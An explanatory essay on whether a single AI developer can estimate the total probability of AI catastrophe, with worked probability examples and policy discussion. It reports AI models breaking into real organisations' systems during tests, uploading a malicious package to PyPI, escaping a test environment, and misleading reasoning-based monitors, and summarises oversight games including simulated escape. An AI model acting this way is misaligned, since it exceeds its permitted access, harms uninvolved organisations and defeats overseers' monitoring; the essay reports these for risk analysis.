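# Can a Single AI Developer Estimate the Total Probability of AI Catastrophe?

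## The figures in dispute and why developers are asked for them

Some researchers and campaigners want the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to publish their estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. These companies decide what to build and when to release it, and they hold most of the evidence about what their systems can do. Anthropic has prepared a warning to prospective shareholders about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). If a company believes these risks exist, outsiders have good reason to ask how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

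One answer is that no single company can know the total probability of an AI catastrophe, because it also depends on rival developers, governments, and everyone who uses AI or defends against it. On this view, a company can at most estimate how much its own systems add to the risk. Anthropic states the premise of this answer in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, which says that the overall level of risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one".

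The reply is that a company can estimate the total without knowing what its rivals will do, by stating its assumptions about them and giving the probability that follows. If several companies adopted the same assumptions, outsiders could compare their figures and perhaps combine them.

Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people are referring to different numbers, so the first step is to distinguish those numbers.

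### What a probability of catastrophe has to specify

The claim "There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" has a definite meaning only if its author specifies which event counts as a catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, whose AI systems could cause the event, and what the author assumes about everyone else.

A figure that circulated in September 2026 shows how much detail an estimate can lose when it is reported. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability at more than 10%. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, described the event as the death of everyone. A photo caption in The Straits Times referred to AI that "could kill humans within the next decade", which gives a period but, without the word "all", describes a far smaller event. Because both versions contain "could", the 10% might refer to the deaths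 themselves or to AI becoming able to cause them. The estimate presumably covers every developer's systems. As quoted, it includes no assumptions about governments, competitors or defences, so the reader has to guess that Hubinger averaged over what he expects of them.

The choice of event matters because definitions of catastrophic risk differ. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on large AI developers, sets numerical thresholds. In the text held by the document archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk concerns a single incident in which an advanced model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with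 no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the term's plain meaning. It gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and deals with the Californian definition in separate documents.

An AI agent that, acting unsupervised, ran a cyberattack destroying $2 billion of property would meet the Californian test but fall far short of Anthropic's. Conversely, a slow destabilisation of global systems, made up of thousands of small incidents, could fit Anthropic's description even if no single incident met the law's. There is therefore no fixed factor for converting a probability of one kind of catastrophe into a probability of the other. A developer could consistently believe in a 30% chance of a Californian catastrophe over ten years and a 1% chance of the kind Anthropic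 describes (both figures are invented for illustration).

Probabilities are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two American safety limits: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. The aircraft limit allows far more risk over a year, even though its number is ten times smaller. A hazard of 1 in 100,000 per hour, sustained for all 8,760 hours of a year, gives a probability of about 8%, more than 800 times the reactor limit. Similarly, a 10% probability over a decade is roughly 1% a year if the hazard stays constant, but it probably doesn't for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

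### Total risk, own risk, uplift and conditional estimates

The remaining two items, whose systems count and what the author assumes about everyone else, separate four quantities that people often run together.

Suppose ten groups of campers each light a fire in a dry forest on the same night. One group, a family, rings its fire with stones and keeps water beside it, and with those precautions the fire has a 1% chance of spreading to the forest. The other nine groups are less careful, and each of their fires has a 3% chance of spreading. Assume that whether each fire spreads is independent of the others.

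| Quantity | For an AI developer | At the campsite |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | The probability that AI from any source causes a catastrophe within a stated period | At least one of the ten fires spreads: 1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁹ = 24.74% |
| Own risk | The probability that one developer's systems cause a catastrophe, after counting its safeguards | The family's fire spreads: 1% |
| Uplift, or marginal risk | Total risk if the developer acts, minus total risk if it does not | 24.74% with the family's fire, less 23.98% without it: 0.76 percentage points |
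| Conditional estimate | A probability that holds if stated assumptions about the rest of the world are true | At least one fire spreads, if all ten groups are as careful as the family: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.56% |

The family can work out its own risk by looking at its own fire. It can also work out the conditional estimate, which assumes that everyone behaves as it does. For AI, the equivalent is to assume that every developer has models and practices like those of the company making the estimate (the similar-practices assumption). This is one of many possible assumptions. The family could instead assume that half the other groups let their fires burn unattended, and it would get a different conditional estimate. But it cannot present 9.56% as the total, because its neighbours are not in fact that careful.

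Uplift is slightly smaller than own risk in this example because on some nights another group's fire would have burned the forest anyway. The gap can be much wider, and uplift can even fall below zero, once other people react. If the family joins a neighbour instead of lighting its own fire, the larger crowd might build up the neighbour's fire until its chance of spreading rises from 3% to 5%. The total risk without the family's fire would then be about 25.5%, higher than the 24.7% with it. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The example doesn't show whether that is true of AI, only that a developer's uplift, unlike its own risk, depends on what others do when it holds back.

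### The trouble with "absolute risk"

Published documents mostly don't use these four names. They contrast "marginal" risk with "absolute" risk, and "absolute risk" can refer to three of the four quantities.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, define absolute risk as "the total amount of risk", which is 24.74% for the whole campsite. Anthropic promises in its policy to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" for each threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. It explains the phrase as the risk left after its own safeguards, which is own risk, the family's 1%. Later in the policy, it refers to the "absolute" level of risk that systems such as its own impose across the industry. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company defined "absolute" risk more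 exactly, as the level of risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's, which is a conditional estimate, the 9.56%.

So someone who hears that the absolute risk at the campsite is low may have heard about any of three figures, the largest about 25 times the smallest. Careful readers confuse them too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report for covering both kinds of risk, and paraphrased the absolute kind as the absolute risk "from this". That phrase naturally reads as own risk, but the February definition concerns a hypothetical industry made up of developers like Anthropic.

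"Marginal risk" is steadier, but it needs a baseline, and people choose different ones. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the world at some earlier date (for instance, with only the AI models of 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The baseline for uplift, as defined above, is the same world in the same period without the developer's action. SB 53 also contains a baseline, in an exception. Developers may leave out risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, but only, in AGORA's copy of the law, from a source "other than a foundation model" (foundation models are general-purpose AI models). A developer may therefore discount information the user could have found in a library, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot.

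### Who has asked developers for what

The best-known request for a number came from Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for safe AI. California's legislature and Anthropic have since proposed reporting requirements that call for written assessments but do not ask any developer for the total probability of catastrophe.

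In May 2025, Tegmark told The Guardian that AI firms "have to calculate the percentage" (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He meant the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark had himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

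The paper by Engels, Tegmark and colleagues shows how such a calculation might begin. The researchers had language models play four games against each other. In each, a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini", for example by auditing a program in which the Houdini has hidden a harmful flaw. They used the win rates to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Then they considered a chain of supervision in which a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so they multiplied the links' probabilities of success and looked for the number of links that made the product largest. For a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the calculated chance of success was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party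 game Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden flaws, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company.

Three of those four results imply a failure rate near Tegmark's 90%, and the debating game implies one near 48%. The spread is a reason not to rely on any of them, and Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. It matters more to the dispute that each figure applies to only one attempt to control one system. It specifies no time period, doesn't account for competitors, and leaves out every catastrophe in which an obedient AI helps a malicious person. In the terms above, it is part of a developer's own risk.

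Calculating a total from the chance for a single system requires information that the definition doesn't include. If each attempt at control had a 1% chance of failing, and developers around the world made 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be nearly 40%. With five attempts it would be about 5%. No company decides by itself how many attempts there will be. Tegmark also told The Guardian that a consensus figure from several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. A consensus makes most sense for a number the companies have in common, such as the chance that anybody loses control. That brings his proposal closer to an estimate of the total, even though the definition covers only a single system.

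SB 53 became law four months after Tegmark's appeal. Under it, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. These assessments concern the developer's own contribution to risk, since the statutory definition covers what "a frontier developer's" model will contribute to. The law does not require a probability, so a developer can comply in prose. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage such risks.

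Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) goes further, proposing that governments require large developers to issue a risk report at least every six months. Each report would describe what the developer's models can do, the threat models it tracks, and the risk that remains after safeguards in each of four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal again concerns the developer's own risk and does not ask for a numerical estimate. It recommends following SB 53's definition of catastrophe, which differs from the one in Anthropic's own policy.

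In its proposal, Anthropic wants a reader with only the public information to be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything. It also wants an independent evaluator to declare publicly any disagreement with the developer's overall assessment. Both are good tests of a report, but they are hard to apply when the risk is assessed in words. Two people can agree that a risk is "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and neither will find out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later changed its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". An outsider can't tell from the two labels alone whether the estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

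## What the total depends on and how much of it one firm can see

The argument that a firm cannot know the total starts from a textbook formula, the law of total probability. Divide everything that might be true of the outside world into separate states, exactly one of which will turn out to hold. Then:

Total risk = Σₛ P(s) × P(catastrophe | s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, P(catastrophe | s) is the probability of catastrophe in that state, and Σₛ means summing the products over all states.

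In one possible state, two rivals have models as capable as the firm's own, and one of them has poor safeguards. The best freely downloadable model is six months behind, a dozen groups are trying to make a dangerous pathogen, no large country requires safety tests, and hospitals take a month to install security updates. Changing any of these details may change the probability of catastrophe. Five outside inputs with only three settings each produce 243 states, and the firm needs two numbers for each state.

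In practice, a firm would merge states whose differences hardly matter. It would still need some view of each input, and it can see some inputs much better than others.

| Input | What a firm can see, and how | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Its own models and safeguards | Test results, records of use, reports from staff | Abilities that its tests miss, and activity that nobody checks |
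| Competitors' models and safeguards | Released products, safety documents, disclosures of incidents | Unreleased models, internal use, many security measures |
| Freely downloadable models | The models themselves, which it can run, alter and test | Who uses them, and what for |
| Number and intent of attackers | Misuse that it catches on its own products, government warnings | People who use other products or have not yet acted |
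| Government action | Laws, bills, official statements | Secret programmes and future decisions |
| Society's defences | Published accounts of attacks and exercises | Performance against an attack that nobody has tried |

### Attackers, governments and defences

Freely downloadable models are the easiest outside input to examine. A firm can run one on its own computers, strip out the safeguards as an attacker would, and measure what the model can then do. But people who run their own copies don't send usage records to anyone, so the firm learns very little about what they are doing with the model.

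With attackers the difficulty is the reverse, because a firm sees their actual behaviour but only a skewed sample of it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes groups that the company observed abusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, so it covers only attackers who chose Claude and were caught. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such a record, and those who use a downloaded model can't appear at all. For biological weapons there was hardly any public record. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* that, according to Anthropic in September 2026, no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for that purpose.

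Firms make estimates anyway. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered well-resourced groups that might develop a new biological weapon. By Mowshowitz's account, it put the chance that a given group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid at 1–10%, and the chance that the weapon is then released, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500, a 400-fold range. With ten such groups, the total would be between roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the extremes Mowshowitz reports. He thought the chances of an attempt and of a release both looked too low given the historical record, and he asked how many groups there were supposed to be, which Anthropic can't determine from its usage logs.

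A firm can read every law and bill, and may talk to officials every week, but it still has to guess what governments will do next. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it hoped that by the time its models reached the higher capability levels, governments would recognise the dangers and help put in place safeguards that no company could manage alone. This was a hope rather than a forecast, but the company had built part of its strategy on it. In a February 2026 post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic acknowledged that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

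Society's defences may be the hardest input to measure, because the most informative experiment is a real attack. Anthropic ran such an experiment by accident in 2026, when its models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, as the company explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed. One model had also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner. These incidents showed that the registry's defences worked fairly quickly and that several other defences didn't work at all, but no firm can deliberately collect such evidence across an economy.

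### Two rivals and an 82-fold range

Competitors deserve an example of their own, since they are the outsiders that firms most often mention. Suppose Firm A puts its own risk at 0.1% a year. It has two rivals, and the most it can say about each is that the rival's own risk lies somewhere between 0.01% and 5% a year. (All of these figures are invented.) If the three risks are independent, the same calculation as for the campfires gives the total:

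- with both rivals at 0.01%, the total is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999² = 0.12%;
- with both rivals at 5%, the total is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95² = 9.8%.

The second figure is about 82 times the first, yet A's own risk is 0.1% in both. (A's uplift barely moves either, provided the rivals don't react to what A does.)

To get from this range to a single number, A has to supply the P(s) terms in the formula. If it considers each rival equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of the range, and treats the two rivals as independent, the total is 5.0%. If it gives each rival a 90% chance of being at the bottom, the total is 1.1%. The two calculations use the same information about A's own systems and differ only in what A believes about its rivals' systems.

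Treating the three firms' risks as independent is also an assumption about the rivals. One trick for getting round safeguards might work on all three firms' models, and the same attackers would use it on whichever they tried first. If the three firms' catastrophes overlapped completely in this way, the total would equal the largest of the three risks, which would be between 0.1% and 5%. Williams and colleagues point out that if several dangerous models escaped human control, they might also amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, in which case even 9.8% could be too low.

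Anthropic also says that the overall risk depends on many developers, but it said so to explain a change in its commitments. Its previous policy promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

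This argument is about whether a firm can control the total, which is different from whether it can estimate it. A coastal town can't stop hurricanes, but it can estimate the chance of one, though it has decades of storm records to work from. How well a firm can estimate the total depends on how much comparable information it has about everyone else, and so largely on how well it can judge its rivals.

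### Why rivals are hard to judge

Writing for GovAI in October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if it could "rigorously confirm" that a rival had such a model. Williams and colleagues concluded that confirming this would be very difficult.

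The company would first have to establish what the rival's model can do. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and technical papers, which can be incomplete, exaggerate performance, or use tests that don't match the company's own.

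Next, the company would have to judge the rival's safeguards, which are harder to see than capabilities. Companies keep some safeguards secret for competitive or security reasons. Watching how a model behaves may not reveal what its developer did before releasing it, and two companies can achieve equivalent protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are poorly placed to measure anyone else's. Finally, the company would have to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total, which requires deciding how large an increase counts as meaningful.

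A firm's motives make its estimates even less reliable. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own safety measures and underrate its competitors', especially under commercial pressure. In the example of the three firms, that bias would make A's 0.1% too low and its estimates for the rivals too high. But a firm that wanted to calm the public would be tempted to understate all three. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell which bias affected it.

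The companies say that the total depends on competitors they do not control, yet some of their rules can operate only if they know what those competitors are doing. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still contains commitments for situations in which "we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Such commitments will never take effect unless a firm can sometimes judge its rivals well enough to act on that judgement.

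### How well a firm knows its own part

The example so far has assumed that Firm A knows its own contribution, 0.1%. The claim that a firm can estimate its own contribution but not the total depends on the same assumption, and two disclosures by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 give reason to question that assumption.

One concerned the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on any exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors help train its models by talking to them and rating their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web quoted these details from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and Mowshowitz, citing the same report, gives the same two figures.

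The cause was a marker meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any of the company's review systems. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts picked at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

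Anthropic therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, and the review supports that. But the gap still reveals a problem for probability estimates, because the risk report that Anthropic published in February, while the filters were still off, left out this part of the company's risk entirely. Anthropic now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also said that the discovery made other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely, and it revised its February rating.

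The other disclosure concerned the security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six, making up three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure the next day. The exercises required the models to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

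In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) stressed that, by the company's account, the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no others. A week later, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment describing a fourth incident, from January. The review had missed it because its automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff came across while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

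These events were rare even where Anthropic was looking for them. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding even one. Anthropic had the evidence in its files for months without noticing these events.

Anthropic's view of the cause also changed. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements about their own beliefs. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning missed the PyPI incident,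 because the reasoning led those monitors to conclude, too, that nothing real was at stake.

### Why missed incidents change the estimate

None of these incidents was anywhere near a catastrophe, but they still affect a firm's estimate, because much of the evidence that its own risk is low consists of not having seen anything worse. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's August report, identifies this pattern in the company's argument. Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would probably have noticed a given kind of misalignment, that it hasn't, and that the misalignment is therefore unlikely.

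The reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how likely the firm is to notice a problem. Suppose, as an illustration, that a firm starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and then sees no sign of one. The chance that the tendency exists falls to 1.1% if the firm's monitoring would have caught it 90% of the time, but only to 7.2% if the monitoring would have caught it 30% of the time. So a firm that discovers its monitoring is worse than it thought may have to raise its risk estimate several times over, even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August analysis that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

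Testing has also become less informative. Anthropic has an unreleased system, Model 2, that it uses heavily inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of this model than in those from earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models' abilities. In biology, its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. A long laboratory trial could reveal more, but Anthropic noted in February that more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

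A firm can also have good data and still overlook a route to disaster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not object to how Anthropic presented the available evidence in its February report, but objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

A firm's own risk also depends on conditions outside the firm. The chance that somebody uses A's models to make a weapon depends on how many people want one and how good public health surveillance is, so A's 0.1% estimate already includes guesses about attackers and defences. If the number of capable attackers doubled, A's own risk would rise without any change in its models. This weakens the claim that a firm can know its own risk but not the total, because both depend on some of the same unknowns.

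How much an error in A's estimate of its own risk matters depends on its rivals' risks. Suppose A's risk is 1%, ten times its estimate of 0.1%. If both rivals are at 5%, the total rises only from 9.8% to 10.7%. If both are at 0.01%, it rises from 0.12% to 1.0%, and A's mistake accounts for nearly all of that total. If A knows only that its own risk is between 0.01% and 1%, the highest possible total is about 355 times the lowest, up from 82 times.

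Still, a firm has far better access to its own systems than to anyone else's. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could search hundreds of millions of its own transcripts in a few weeks, but it couldn't have searched any of OpenAI's. A firm can therefore find out more about its own part of the total than about the rest, but only if something prompts it to look. In Anthropic's case, the prompt often came from outside. OpenAI's announcement led it to review the test runs. The Next Web reported that an outside tip led the company to contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to its models. The British government's AI Security Institute told it about another incident, from the institute's own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

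### What a firm can learn about its rivals

A developer can also learn about its rivals, which is the main reply to the claim that they are unknowable. It can use a competitor's public models like any other customer and run many of its own tests on them. It can read the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, and cite an exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can also learn from each other's accounts of accidents. After OpenAI described how its models had reached Hugging Face, Anthropic built a test inspired by parts of that attack and tried it on its own models.

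Government evaluators may be the best source, because they can see models before release and have less reason to flatter them. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the AI Security Institute is much better at finding new ways around Claude's safeguards than Anthropic's other search methods are. An evaluator that good could apply the same methods to several firms and publish a comparison that none of them could produce alone.

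Independent reviewers can also help, but what they learn depends on what the developer lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For its investigation of the security incidents, METR negotiated much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. A rival firm would learn much more from what METR published than it could find out by itself.

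All of these sources work much better for models that the public can use than for models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's competitors, for example, could not have bought access to Model 2. Yet internal models matter most to one of the main threat models, sabotage by a misaligned AI. Anthropic says in its policy that, in the near term, this threat is likely to be most relevant to systems used extensively within major AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and tested. So a firm can probably judge the risk that someone misuses a rival's chatbot much better than the risk that the rival loses control of a system it uses internally.

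Even partial information would help Firm A considerably. If it could combine these sources to narrow its estimate of each rival's own risk from 0.01–5% to 0.1–1%, the total would lie between 0.30% and 2.1%, a sevenfold range instead of an 82-fold one. Testing released products would not be enough to narrow the estimates this much, because if a rival's risk were 5%, almost all of it might come from a model that Firm A has never seen.

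## When uplift can be estimated without knowing the total

A firm may be able to estimate its uplift without being able to estimate the total, even though uplift is the difference between two totals, because a difference can be known when neither quantity is. Someone whose bathroom scales read three kilograms too high can still weigh a cat by stepping on them with it and then without it, since both readings contain the same error and subtraction removes it. The method fails if the error changes between readings.

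The formula for total probability shows when a firm's ignorance of the outside world cancels in the same way. Write P₁ for probabilities if the firm acts and P₀ for probabilities if it doesn't. Uplift then has two parts:

Uplift = direct effect + effect through others

Direct effect = Σₛ P₀(s) × [P₁(catastrophe | s) − P₀(catastrophe | s)]

Effect through others = Σₛ [P₁(s) − P₀(s)] × P₁(catastrophe | s)

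The direct effect is the risk a firm adds if the rest of the world stays as it would have been anyway. The effect through others comes from changes the firm causes in the rest of the world, for example by making its rivals hurry. A firm can ignore its uncertainty about the outside world if its action makes the same difference to the risk in every state of that world and doesn't change how likely each state is. Only some threats come close to meeting these conditions.

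### Independent risks

Take Firm A again, with its own risk at 0.1% a year and two rivals somewhere between 0.01% and 5% each. The rivals' joint risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, is between 0.02% and 9.75%. If the three risks are independent and the rivals behave the same way with or without A, then A makes a difference only when its systems cause a catastrophe and the rivals' systems don't:

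Uplift = 0.1% × (1 − rivals' joint risk)

A's uplift is 0.100 percentage points at the bottom of the range and 0.090 at the top. The total varies 82-fold across that range, but A's uplift varies by only about a tenth, so the claim is right in this case. Even if rivals had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, A's uplift would fall only to 0.05 points.

Uncertainty about A itself does not cancel. If A's own risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, its uplift has at least the same hundredfold range, however much A learns about its rivals.

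Loss of control probably fits this case best, because each firm that trains a dangerous system adds another chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and note that a second such model could double the probability.

Still, the risks may not be independent. Firms that train similar models in similar ways could all produce the same hidden flaw. Suppose A's systems would cause a catastrophe only in circumstances where a rival's systems would cause one too. A's own risk would still be 0.1%, but its uplift would be zero. But if escaped models helped one another, A's uplift could be greater than its own risk. A would have to know how its rivals train their models to find out which case is closer to the truth.

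### Attackers who can choose between models

In deliberate misuse, the attacker chooses whichever model helps most. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody attempts a catastrophic attack this year, and that the attempt can't succeed without AI but has a 10% chance of succeeding with A's model.

If no rival's model is any help, A's uplift is 1% × 10% = 0.1 percentage points. If a rival's model would also give the attacker a 10% chance, A's uplift is zero, because the attacker would do just as well without A. If the rival's model would give a 6% chance, A's uplift is 1% × (10% − 6%) = 0.04 points. A's tests of its own model would give the same results in all three cases.

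In this case, A could work out the total risk from this threat but not its own uplift, which is the reverse of the claim. As long as no rival's model helps the attacker more than A's does, the total risk from this attacker is 0.1%, and A could calculate that from its own tests and the chance of an attempt.

One danger of publishing uplift alone is that two firms with equally helpful models could each correctly report zero uplift, because an attacker denied one model could use the other, while the risk of a successful attack stayed at 0.1%. Williams and colleagues describe a parallel in law. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

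An equally helpful rival model doesn't guarantee zero uplift. Williams and colleagues point out that for uplift to be zero, attackers must also know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. If only 70% of the attackers who would have used A's model would find and adopt the alternative, A's uplift is 0.03 points. Attackers may also gain from combining a model with another even if it has good safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combining models made several kinds of misuse much more successful than using either model alone.

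Estimated uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, and the companies' own policies use different ones. In the policies that Williams and colleagues reviewed, Meta treated a model as reaching its critical threshold only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model". Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". If a rival already sold an equally helpful model, Firm A's uplift would be zero under Meta's test but might be the full 0.1 points under Amazon's, depending on whether "existing tools" included the rival's chatbot.

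A firm can put an upper limit on its uplift by testing freely downloadable models, which Microsoft's policy explicitly included in its baseline. If the best of them would give an attacker a 6% chance of success, A's uplift is at most 0.04 points, provided that attackers know about the downloadable model, can use it, and gain nothing by combining it with A's. A better model from another company could only lower A's uplift, so A can calculate this limit without knowing anything about its rivals' secret models.

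*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies did not clearly assess how much risk downloadable models added beyond the risk already posed by closed models or older technology. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

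*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for estimating the uplift from downloadable models. The assessor has to specify the threat, analyse the risk that already exists without the models, and then analyse the existing defences before estimating what the models add. Estimating uplift therefore requires much of the outside knowledge that made the total hard to estimate.

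### From an experiment to a probability

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps with misuse is to give two groups of people the same task and let only one use AI. Dividing the AI group's success rate by the other group's gives a risk ratio. A ratio of 2 means people with AI succeeded twice as often.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without language models (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off (77 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus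 from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

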